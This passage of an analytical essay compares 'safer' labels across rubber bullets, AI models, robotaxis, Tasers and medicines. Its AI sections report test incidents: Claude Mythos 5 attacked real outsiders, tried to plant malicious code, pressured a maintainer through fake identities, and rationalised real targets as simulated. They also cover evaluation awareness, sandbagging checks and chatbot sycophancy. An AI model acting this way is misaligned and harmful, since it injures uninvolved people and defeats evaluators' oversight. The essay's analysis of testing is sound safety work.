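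In the data, recalls are linked to missing validation, but the link is hard to interpret. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. On its own, this is weak evidence that skipping trials leads to recalls. If nine in ten of *all* the devices had no trial, we would expect about nine in ten recalled devices to have none even if trials made no difference. The letter does compare devices with and without trials, but nobody assigned devices to have a trial or not, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Most of the recalls involved publicly traded companies, TechTarget reports. Those companies probably sell more units, and hospitals are more likely to notice a fault in a device used by a thousand of them than in one used by ten. A company that pays for a trial may also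 be more careful about everything else.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the letter's figures. This statement is a reason for some caution about the figures, but not a correction of them.

Even so, judging by the letter, better testing would probably have caught some of these faults. Clinical trials are good at finding wrong measurements and diagnoses, and many of the recalls came too soon for the faults to have needed years to develop. Many of the devices had no trial at all. But requiring one would not be enough. Healthcare Brew cites a March 2025 review which found that AI programs with strong results before approval often do worse across a wide range of real clinics. A trial in one well-equipped hospital, with good scanners and typical patients, would have the same weakness as firing rubber bullets at sheep on a range, because neither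 test reproduces the varied conditions of actual use.

The comparison with the rubber bullet is only partial. Both products reached users with little evidence from realistic conditions. But a recall shows that a device had a fault, not that it hurt a patient, and nothing in the letter suggests that manufacturers knew about the faults and kept quiet. The FDA's recall records are also public, so outsiders could count the failures within months, whereas the surgeons in Belfast had to compile their own list.

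### The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted on the live internet against people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

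AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as was standard in its cyber tests, to find out what the models could do at their most capable. Nobody had claimed that the models were safe in this form, but AISI had wrongly assumed that agents could have open internet access during such a test without bothering anyone outside it. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction.

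In August, incidents of this kind led Anthropic to raise its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. This was a sensible, small-scale use of precautionary classification.

To find this behaviour, Anthropic needed a test with a hard task, a long run and a real internet connection, rather than more testing time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. At that rate, 13 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Anthropic has since added scenarios to its automated audit in which the model cannot finish its task without breaking out of its test environment. In these scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to reach outside considerably more than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did. The new scenarios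 are an improvement, but Anthropic added them after the model had been in use for weeks.

The share of nine in 43, or 21%, is weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary work. A setup mistake made the task look impossible in a number of runs, which may have pushed the agents towards desperate methods, although some behaved this way even with correct instructions. The filters were also off, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

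The results also don't show that other models are free of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their runs. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and found similar results in models from several developers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

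This case is the least like the rubber bullet of the three. The behaviour appeared in a test, the testers stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert, and AISI published its account a week later. AISI found no sign of similar activity outside testing, but admitted that the margin had been narrow in several instances and had depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

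Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other occasions on which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet connection. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

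Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the evidence of this incident already existed when Anthropic decided to release the model, but nobody had noticed it. A longer test would have produced more unread transcripts.

### Long conversations and vulnerable users

Many safety tests send a model one request and grade one reply, while a person in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of endorsing a dangerous idea in any one reply. If the replies were independent, it would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 replies. In practice, each reply depends on the conversation so far, so one agreeable answer can lead to another. ChatGPT can also remember things from earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen this memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did so.

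Averages can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a new version in an A/B test harms 1% of users, and 60% of the rest prefer it. Even if every harmed user votes against it, overall support falls only from 60% to 59.4%. In practice, many harmed users would not vote against it. Someone who is furious with a relative may well press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees that the relative is a monster.

OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It said it had seen less of this use a year earlier and had not made it a priority.

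### New tools and later versions

A model that can only write text can describe an attack on a software project, but one with internet access can attempt it. The same tendency therefore becomes more dangerous when a developer adds a tool, even if the model has not changed. In the AISI case, by contrast, the tool stayed the same and the models became able to do much more with it.

Tools also make testing slower, because an agent's worst behaviour may appear only after many steps. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use, and that Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to test long tasks on a network in a short period.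 A longer review would probably have helped, because the model might spend much of a day on a single task.

Developers also change products after classifying them. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each update could combine many small changes, which staff first tested separately. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early view was that together they had made the model sycophantic. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten changes make 45 pairs, plus many larger groups. OpenAI rightly tested the combined model, but it had no test for sycophancy.

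The rubber bullet comparison fits best here because the Army also increased its round's charge after approving it. In both cases, the people responsible thought the change was a modest improvement. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, and promised to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as well as major ones.

A company can also change how its product behaves by adjusting the filters around a model, without changing the model it classified. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated investigations of the model underlying Claude Fable 5.1, but only about 720 of the complete product, in which older models answer the requests that the filters flag. The complete product did slightly worse on several measures because the older models behaved less well. They were also less able to help anyone do serious damage, so using them may still be worthwhile.

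### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it might be in a test, could undermine even a test with realistic users, tools and conversations. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this about as often as earlier models. But the count misses any case where a model treats a situation as a test without saying so.

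To look for this, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity at a given point into ordinary words. One of Anthropic's examples is close to the situation that OpenAI had failed to test. In a simulated conversation spread over many months, a user became heavily dependent on Mythos 5.1. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting friends, family and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool described the model's internal state in terms such as a "reward-model scoring example". The model's visible reasoning didn't consider that the conversation might be a role-play or a test until much later, and then only briefly.

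The descriptions are themselves the output of an AI system and may be wrong. Anthropic applied the tool mostly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, from an early version of the model, so the examples do not show how common the pattern is. Awareness of being tested also does not reliably produce good behaviour. In some transcripts, the model complied with a request even though the tool indicated that it had recognised a test of whether it would refuse.

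The newest measurements are of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports them from the model's system card. An AI investigator examined transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant both that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made.

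| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are worrying, but they do not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in 43%, or any other share, of real conversations, because all the transcripts came from tests. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Awareness could have led the model to decide against deceiving somebody, or just to use a more careful tone. It would also help to know how often the same method finds "awareness" in conversations with real users. If the model suspects a test nearly as often in those conversations, it cannot be very effective at saving its good behaviour for tests.

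As a rough calculation, suppose that Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves in the 43% of transcripts where it recognises a test, and behaves as it would in ordinary use in the other 57%. The audit would then detect 57% of the misbehaviour, so the true rate would be 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75, times the measured rate. That error is tolerable for most purposes, but the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every kind of test. This is doubtful, because the most dangerous scenarios are often the most artificial. If the model recognised every test of one particular danger, the audit could measure a rate of zero for that danger however high the true rate was, and the overall figure of 43% would not reveal the gap.

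Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5.1 had deliberately underperformed (sandbagged) on tests of dangerous abilities. An AI grader read 800 transcripts from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests and found no clear sign of it. By the rule of three, sandbagging that the grader could recognise would appear in fewer than about 0.4% of such transcripts. But the audit relied on what the model wrote and did, so it would have missed sandbagging that looked like a real failure and that the model's text didn't reveal.

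### When the model takes real life for a test

The danger in the AISI incident was that a model might behave worse when it suspected a test, whereas most worries about evaluation awareness assume it will behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. A model that wrongly concludes this can harm real people while its reasoning treats them as part of an exercise.

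Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation may not have been an honest mistake, if a model can make one. The model frequently attacked even when, asked directly by researchers, it answered that attacking would harm real people. This suggests that the belief was at least sometimes a convenient conclusion that let the model finish its task. In August, AISI had said its evidence on what the agent believed was mixed. By October, AISI (2026) was treating alignment failures as a contributing cause, alongside the weaknesses in its own setup.

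Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat terrible behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning includes the words "this is only a simulation". They are probably right, since the same reasoning appeared when the people were real. Anthropic now tests directly whether a model will take harmful actions after concluding that its surroundings are not real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were both significantly less likely to do so than Mythos 5, which is encouraging, although these scenarios were simulations too.

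A good result on one such test does not reliably predict a good result on another. Souly and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case. That result is still valid, but it concerned older models working as coding assistants and did not predict what Mythos 5 would do in a cybersecurity exercise. AISI describes finding out whether a model *will* misbehave as a much harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

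The most direct way to learn whether a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results is to compare them with the same model's behavior in use. OpenAI's replays of past ChatGPT conversations come closest to this comparison. Real people had written the messages, so they contained fewer clues that the model was being tested. Agents are harder to check this way because replaying their work means simulating the files, websites and people they dealt with, and each simulation can give the model another clue.

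## Whether a tool labelled safer replaces a worse one or adds harm

Better tests of the rubber bullet would have taken time, and meanwhile soldiers facing riots would have had little but CS gas and their rifles. If some of them would have used the rifles, more people would have died the longer testing went on. This is the best argument for bringing in the weapon early, and ministry officials gave it in 1977. Dr Mawhinney, a Northern Ireland minister, made a stronger version of it in November 1991, when he said that the only realistic alternatives to plastic bullets were live rounds or withdrawal from the scene (Statewatch, *Plastic bullets in Northern Ireland*, 1992).

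### Thirty rifle shots

Whether the argument works depends on a few numbers. Suppose soldiers fire *r* baton rounds, and a share *s* of those rounds each take the place of one rifle shot. If a rifle shot kills with probability *d*_L and a baton round with probability *d*_R, then

lives saved = *r*(*s* × *d*_L − *d*_R).

The weapon saves lives if *s* is greater than *d*_R / *d*_L.

Three deaths in 55,834 rounds give a *d*_R of about 1 in 18,600. For the rifle, assume for now that one shot in ten kills. The break-even share is then about 1 in 1,900, or 30 of all the rubber bullets ever fired. On that assumption, the weapon saved lives if it prevented more than about one rifle shot every two months across the whole of Northern Ireland. (Three deaths are too few to fix the rate precisely. Allowing for that, the number of prevented shots needed could be anywhere from 6 to 88.)

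One death in ten shots is close to the rate on Bloody Sunday, 30 January 1972, when soldiers killed 13 people at a civil rights march in Derry. Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010) found in *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry* that one company fired more than 100 rounds after it drove into the Bogside district. But many people there were running away, and some soldiers fired from only a few yards.

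Over the whole conflict, a much smaller share of live rounds killed anyone. Hansard (1991) gives about 150,800 live rounds fired by the police and Army since 1970, and an index of deaths on CAIN attributes 357 killings to British forces between 1968 and 1993. That is about one death for every 420 rounds, even counting the people among the 357 who died in other ways. At that rate, the break-even share rises to 1 in 44, or nearly 1,300 prevented shots.

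The right comparison is with how often a rifle shot kills a rioter standing in the open, perhaps 30 metres away, and the higher death rate of one in ten is probably nearer to that. Soldiers presumably fired many of the 150,800 rounds at gunmen behind cover, and no soldier would have answered a sniper with a rubber bullet. The rate of 1 in 420 is therefore surely too low, though one in ten may still be too high.

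### Counting the blinded as well as the dead

The Belfast surgeons counted 17 people with permanent disabilities or disfigurements from 33,000 rounds. Per round, that is nearly ten times the death rate. To include them, somebody has to decide how many disabilities are as bad as one death. If *w* is the weight given to a disability, and *b*_R and *b*_L are the chances that a baton round and a rifle shot permanently disable somebody, the break-even share becomes

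*s* = (*d*_R + *w* × *b*_R) / (*d*_L + *w* × *b*_L).

The table assumes that rifle shots disable people as often as they kill them, which is a guess.

| Chance that a rifle shot kills | Deaths only | Five disabilities count as one death | One disability counts as one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 770 | 1 in 350 |
| 1 in 420 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 8 |

Adding disabilities makes the test up to five times harder to pass, and the surgeons' count of 17 is a minimum. Even so, at the higher rifle death rate and on the strictest weighting, the rubber bullet would have reduced harm overall if it prevented only about 160 rifle shots in more than five years, which it quite possibly did.

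That conclusion is only about the total, though, and much of the harm could still have been unnecessary. Suppose 1 round in 100 replaced a rifle shot, and 1 rifle shot in 10 would have killed. Rubber bullets would then have prevented about 56 deaths and caused three. But the other 99 rounds would have replaced something milder than a rifle shot, or nothing. If soldiers had fired rubber bullets only where they would otherwise have fired a rifle, they would have prevented the same number of deaths and avoided most of the blindings.

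The calculation also gives little support to approving the weapon in 22 days, though the case for having it is much better. Soldiers fired only 238 rubber bullets in 1970. On the same assumptions, holding the weapon back until January 1971 would have led to about 0.25 more expected deaths, or two or three if one round in ten had replaced a rifle shot. The ministry couldn't have known that soldiers would fire so few, and more violence that autumn would have made the delay deadlier. But six months was ample time to find out where rounds go after they bounce.

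### What the rounds replaced

There seems to be no record of how often a soldier with a baton gun would otherwise have used a rifle, so the evidence on *s* is indirect.

Some of the evidence suggests that rifle fire was a real alternative. In January 1972 Major General Robert Ford, who commanded land forces in Northern Ireland, wrote to his superior about the young rioters in Derry. He said he was coming to the conclusion that the minimum force needed was to shoot selected ringleaders after clear warnings. The Saville Inquiry's report quotes the memorandum and says that Ford did not propose this for the coming march. But he was considering shooting rioters, so a weapon that gave soldiers another option may well have saved lives.

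But the Army had already had rubber bullets for 18 months when Ford wrote that, and the bullets had not removed the temptation to use rifles. On Bloody Sunday, soldiers used both. At one barrier, soldiers answered stones with rubber bullets and a water cannon, and Saville and colleagues judged that they had acted with restraint. Minutes later, soldiers from another unit fired rubber bullets as they got out of their vehicles in the Bogside, then fired rifles. One lieutenant fired his rifle over the heads of a crowd, probably to frighten people into moving on.

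Rifles and rubber bullets were both in heavy use that spring. According to Hansard's *Shooting and Bombing Incidents* (1972), the security forces fired first on 157 occasions in May 1972 alone and returned fire on another 217. There might have been more rifle fire without rubber bullets, so these figures don't show whether rubber bullets replaced any rifle shots.

The official rules allowed baton rounds in situations where few people would have accepted rifle fire. In 1981 the Northern Ireland Secretary, Mr Prior, said the police and Army could use them where there was a risk of "widespread destruction of property" (Hansard, 1981). The National Archives' 1997 briefing compared plastic bullets with hand-to-hand fighting as well as live ammunition. A baton charge also breaks bones, so using baton rounds instead may still reduce harm, but it would prevent far fewer deaths than the comparison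 with rifle fire suggests.

Police in England and Wales, by contrast, used baton rounds as an alternative to lethal weapons against individuals who were threatening others, Anthony G. Williams reports in *Small Arms Review*. They fired about 50 rounds in 37 incidents between 2002 and 2004. About 94% hit, and nobody died or was seriously injured. Fifty rounds are too few to establish a low death rate, since by the rule of three it could have been as high as 6%. But *s* was presumably close to 1, so even a death rate of 6% might have been an improvement on firearms.

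Baton rounds may also have made the riots worse. Wright (2005), in *Violent Peacekeeping*, argues that security forces used such weapons to "augment rather than replace lethal force", and cites a statistical study which suggested that plastic bullets helped lock both sides into violence. In 1978, in *New Police Technologies*, Wright had warned that politicians hand difficult problems to the police or military and get them back "in a more intractable form". Escalation is plausible, but hard to prove from the Northern Irish figures, because soldiers fired baton rounds in response to riots, so the two would rise together even if the rounds didn't make the riots worse. Even a small escalation would matter. If rubber bullets had provoked violence that killed ten more people, they would have needed to prevent 130 rifle shots, rather than 30, to break even on deaths.

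### Tasers in the City of London

People may also use a weapon more readily because it has a mild name. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *Baton Rounds* (2003) quotes a defence journal from January 1973 as saying that the rubber bullet was "designed partly as a public relations exercise". The Commission's researchers thought that officials had repeatedly renamed the weapon to escape bad associations, and had assured people each time that the new version was safer. In 1999 an independent commission on policing recommended training officers to think of baton rounds as they would a firearm. However, nobody seems to have tested whether the name affected how often soldiers fired. Use rose enormously between 1970 and 1972, but violence did too, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the name had an effect.

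The best experiment on a "less lethal" weapon tested the effect of officers carrying it, not the effect of the label. In *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) studied what happened when frontline officers in the City of London police were given Tasers, which deliver electric shocks. Between June 2016 and June 2017, they randomly chose 400 shifts to include an officer carrying a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. The study covered 5,981 incidents.

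Officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on the comparison shifts. Their colleagues without Tasers used it 19% more often, and the increase across the force was 23%. But officers drew their Tasers only nine times and fired them twice, according to the University of Cambridge, so nearly all the extra force must have been of other kinds. The researchers attributed the increase to suspects becoming more aggressive at the sight of a weapon and officers then responding more forcefully. They suggested keeping Tasers out of sight.

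The Police Federation, which represents officers, was unconvinced. In PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, the Federation's spokesman called the number of assaults tiny and pointed out that forces send officers with Tasers to more dangerous incidents. The article also reports the objection that the City of London force is small and untypical, with fewer than 700 officers.

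The Federation is right about the assaults. Six happened on Taser shifts and three on the others, and if Tasers made no difference, nine assaults would still split at least that unevenly about half the time. Taser shifts also had fewer complaints, five against nine, which is equally weak evidence in the other direction. The objection about dangerous incidents is a good one against the 48% figure, because the researchers randomised shifts, not incidents, but it is weaker against the 23% figure. Sending the Taser officer to the worst call on a shift changes who uses force, but shouldn't increase the total amount of force used across the shift.

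"Use of force" covers everything from handcuffing to CS spray, so the increase may have been fairly harmless, and the researchers found no rise in injuries to suspects. More importantly, officers on the comparison shifts were unarmed, so the trial could not test whether Tasers save lives by replacing guns. It is good evidence that adding a weapon to unarmed policing can increase the use of force. Ariel and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had found other benefits of Tasers. The English baton round figures also suggest a benefit, since those officers were choosing between a baton round and a firearm.

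### What labels do to the people who read them

Similarly, a driver who hears that a car has "Autopilot" may stop watching the road, even if the manual says not to. The evidence suggests that wording has a smaller effect than one might expect.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Seeing a braking system as benevolent could encourage people to rely on it too much. The study was an online questionnaire, so it does not show how people would act while driving.

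Certificates seem to have little effect either. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that an agency had certified it, others that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would respect their preferences, and others got no assurance at all. The differences in trust were close to zero. People trusted the adviser much more or less after learning whether their investment had succeeded. (The median investment was 30% larger with the proof, but the abstract gives a median of €65,000 from a stake of €10,000, so at least one figure is wrong.)

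*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one experiment in which labels increased trust in AI and another in which they did not. This may be because labels help most with systems people already trust moderately, and do little for those they trust completely or not at all.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 2,610 people who used an AI that flattered them. A label disclosing the flattery lowered their moral trust in the AI by 0.18 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 43rd percentile, but it had little effect on how much the AI's advice swayed them.

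These experiments suggest that reading a safety label alone does not change most people's behaviour much. The finding about investments is more worrying, because when a harm is rare, nearly every outcome is good. A soldier who has fired fifty rubber bullets without seriously hurting anyone has learned to trust the weapon, regardless of its label.

Labels have more effect when they determine which rules apply. The soldier who shot Stephen Geddis tried to rely on the word "non-lethal" in court, and an AI company can use its classification of a model to decide who gets access. Neither use depends on the public reading the label, so experiments on consumers are a poor guide to how much a classification matters.

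### RAND and the cost of waiting

The most careful argument for early deployment concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), of the American research organisation RAND, compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They found no case in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

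RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* covers 500 scenarios that vary how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Cars that are 10% safer prevent relatively few deaths at first. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015, so if such cars did a tenth of all the driving, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year. The larger benefit is that cars improve faster once they are on the road, so releasing them early means they become 90% safer sooner. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the number of lives saved by early release at thousands over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

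If its assumptions hold, this argument is strong, and "wait until it is perfect" is a bad policy. But a regulator could not apply the 10% rule to deaths, because nobody can measure such a small improvement before release. American drivers have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By a rough calculation, it would take about 60 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, and a company could drive that far only by releasing the cars.

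The benefit also depends on how much human driving the cars replace. By the earlier formula, with miles instead of shots, a car with 90% of the human death rate reduces deaths only if more than 90% of its miles replace human driving. Suppose cheap rides lead people to take extra trips, and 100 million robotaxi miles replace only 80 million human ones. The robotaxis would then cause as many deaths as 90 million miles of human driving, so total deaths would rise in the early years, though later improvement could still make up for this.

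RAND argues that early release is worthwhile largely because developers learn from it. The Army learned much less than it could have from the rubber bullet, because the surgeons' findings apparently never reached the soldiers. An organisation that asks to release a product early so that it can learn from its use should have to show how it will collect the evidence and act on it.

### What 271 million robotaxi miles show

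Robotaxis have now driven enough miles to test part of the argument. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
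| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

These differences are very large. The 95% figure compares about three serious crashes with the 58 expected of human drivers, so chance affects it more, but a rough interval still runs from 85% to 99%. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes at junctions and 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo compiled the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that all operators must file with the US government, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The comparison adjusts for where in each city the cars drive but cannot adjust for time of day. It excludes motorways, and the cities get little snow. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, which makes the comparison appropriate for estimating Waymo's effect on road safety but less useful to a sober passenger deciding whether to drive home.

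A stricter baseline made little difference in a study of insurance claims described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Baselines matter more when comparing cities. Waymo's injury crash rate was higher in Los Angeles than in Phoenix (0.86 against 0.56), but human rates also differed, at 2.49 in Los Angeles, 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a company quoted only its San Francisco result, the figure could be accurate but would be a poor guide to what to expect in Los Angeles.

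Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over the same distance, though Waymo advises against using that rate for its cities. The data strongly suggest that Waymo's cars are safer but do not measure how many lives they save.

Waymo also answers the objection about extra journeys, though its arithmetic is loose. It argues that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars increased the number of crashes. But since its cars have injury crashes at 18% of the human rate, they would increase the number of those crashes if more than 82% of Waymo's own miles were additional, including the miles its cars drive empty between passengers. Waymo doesn't report this share, but its advantage is large enough that it hardly needs to, since a share above 82% seems unlikely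 for a taxi service.

Waymo's record does not carry over to self-driving cars as a class. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Its developers could not fairly cite Waymo's record as evidence of its safety, just as the makers of a new baton round could not fairly cite death figures for an old one.

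Waymo cites RAND to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection, but its recorded safety advantage is much closer to RAND's strict standard than to its permissive one. The results show that a very good system can be much safer than people, but they also don't settle whether releasing a barely better one would have been wise.

### When a comparative label is fair

It is fair to call a baton round "less lethal than a firearm" when an officer fires it at an armed man instead of a bullet. The same description is misleading in a riot where officers fire most rounds when they would otherwise have retreated or charged with batons. A fair label therefore has to state what the product is used for as well as what it is compared with, and whoever issues the label needs some evidence that people use the product that way.

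Measuring substitution is often impossible, but calculating the break-even share is usually easy, and publishing it would let readers judge the risk. There is plenty of room for error if a robotaxi breaks even when 18% of its miles replace human driving, but almost none if it needs 90%. The ministry could have calculated the share for the rubber bullet in 1973, when it had the surgeons' figures. The result would have supported keeping the weapon, and would also have shown how much depended on soldiers not using it where it replaced nothing worse.

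The total amount of use matters for AI systems too. Suppose a new chatbot gives dangerous medical advice half as often per reply as the old one, but people ask it three times as many medical questions because they believe it is safer. It will give 50% more dangerous replies in total. Whether that is worse overall depends on where people would otherwise have taken the extra questions. Those who would have asked a doctor are worse off, but those who would have trusted a random website may not be.

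An AI developer also makes a claim about *s* when it argues that its model adds little danger because attackers could use a competitor's. If a model helps 100 attackers and 60 of them would have got equally good help elsewhere, it has still given the other 40 better help than they would have got elsewhere. A competitor's model that is expensive, refuses more often or works less well is only a partial substitute, so the developer needs evidence of what attackers would actually have used, not just a list of rival models.

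## How to classify a system while the evidence is incomplete

A provisional classification states that its evidence is incomplete and says when and how someone will review it. The Ministry of Defence could have given the rubber bullet one in July 1970 without delaying the weapon. The label might have told soldiers that the round could kill and that Porton Down had tested it in a hurry. It might have added that the ministry would decide in January 1971 whether to keep the round, after comparing the Army's firing records with hospital records of injuries.

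Medicine regulators, police forces and at least one American state already use parts of this idea. Their experience is a better guide for AI than the Army's.

### The black triangle

New medicines in the UK and the EU carry an inverted black triangle (▼) in the patient's leaflet and in the longer summary for doctors. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidelines on labelling of medicinal products* require an explanation beside it that the medicine is "subject to additional monitoring", and text encouraging people to report side effects. The agency adds that the triangle does not mean the medicine is unsafe.

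The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gives the reason in *The Black Triangle Scheme*. Trials involve relatively few patients for a relatively short time, so they reveal only the more common side effects. Rare or slow-developing ones appear after many people have taken the medicine. The UK used the triangle long before the EU adopted it. Pharmafile's *EMA launches 'black triangle' post-marketing scheme* mentions that Vioxx, Avandia and Mediator stayed on the European market for years because nobody detected serious safety problems.

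A medicine normally keeps its triangle for five years, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Additional monitoring*, though an EU committee can decide otherwise. The European Medicines Agency authorised Hukyndra in November 2021 and removed it from its *List of medicines under additional monitoring* when the five years were up.

The five-year rule is simple, but the amount of evidence gathered in that time varies between drugs. A drug for a rare disease might reach 600 people in five years and a common painkiller 6 million. If neither seriously harmed anyone, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of serious harm of 1 in 200 for the first drug and 1 in 2 million for the second, yet both would normally lose the triangle after the same time. Both limits would be higher if doctors failed to report some cases.

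An AI developer could easily copy the triangle. Developers already publish caveats in their system cards, but most customers see only the announcement and the menu where they choose a model. A mark in that menu, with the number of weeks of testing and a button for reporting harm, would reach far more of them. The experiments on warning labels suggest that it would not make users much more careful, but it could get them to report harm, just as the triangle is meant to get doctors to send in reports.

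### Conditional approval

A medicine can get a black triangle by receiving conditional approval. The MHRA's *Black Triangle (▼) medicines part of an EU-wide scheme* explains that this lets a medicine reach patients with unmet needs earlier, while ensuring that more data is generated, submitted, assessed and acted on. In the EU, a conditional authorisation lasts one year, so the company has to apply for renewal annually.

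The Ministry of Defence apparently never acted on Porton Down's 1973 recommendation to study who plastic bullets were likely to hit. If the Army's permission to fire them had lapsed after a year without that study, somebody would probably have carried it out.

In 2017, the European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years of conditional authorisation. Of the 30 medicines authorised this way, 11 had moved to full authorisation, two had left the market for commercial reasons, and the agency had not suspended or revoked any. The agency may have chosen well, or it may have been reluctant to take medicines away from patients who had come to rely on them. Such reluctance among regulators is the usual criticism of conditional approval. A company already selling its product also has little reason to hurry a study that might stop the sales.

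For AI models, the follow-up study also has to finish quickly or examine something that outlasts the model. The models in the trial with 153 novices were obsolete by the time its results appeared. A developer could more usefully promise to study its tests, for example by checking whether high scores on written biology questions predict success in a laboratory, because it will probably use similar tests on the next model.

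### Independent doctors

Britain now asks independent experts about the medical effects of less-lethal weapons. The doctors who felt "thwarted" in 1982 did this work for plastic bullets. The job later went to DOMILL, a subcommittee of the Defence Scientific Advisory Council, and then to SACMILL. The government's page *Scientific Advisory Committee on the Medical Implications of Less-lethal Weapons (SACMILL)* says the committee assesses particular weapons and advises on the risk of injury to particular parts of the body. In December 2025 the government replaced SACMILL with a new expert committee.

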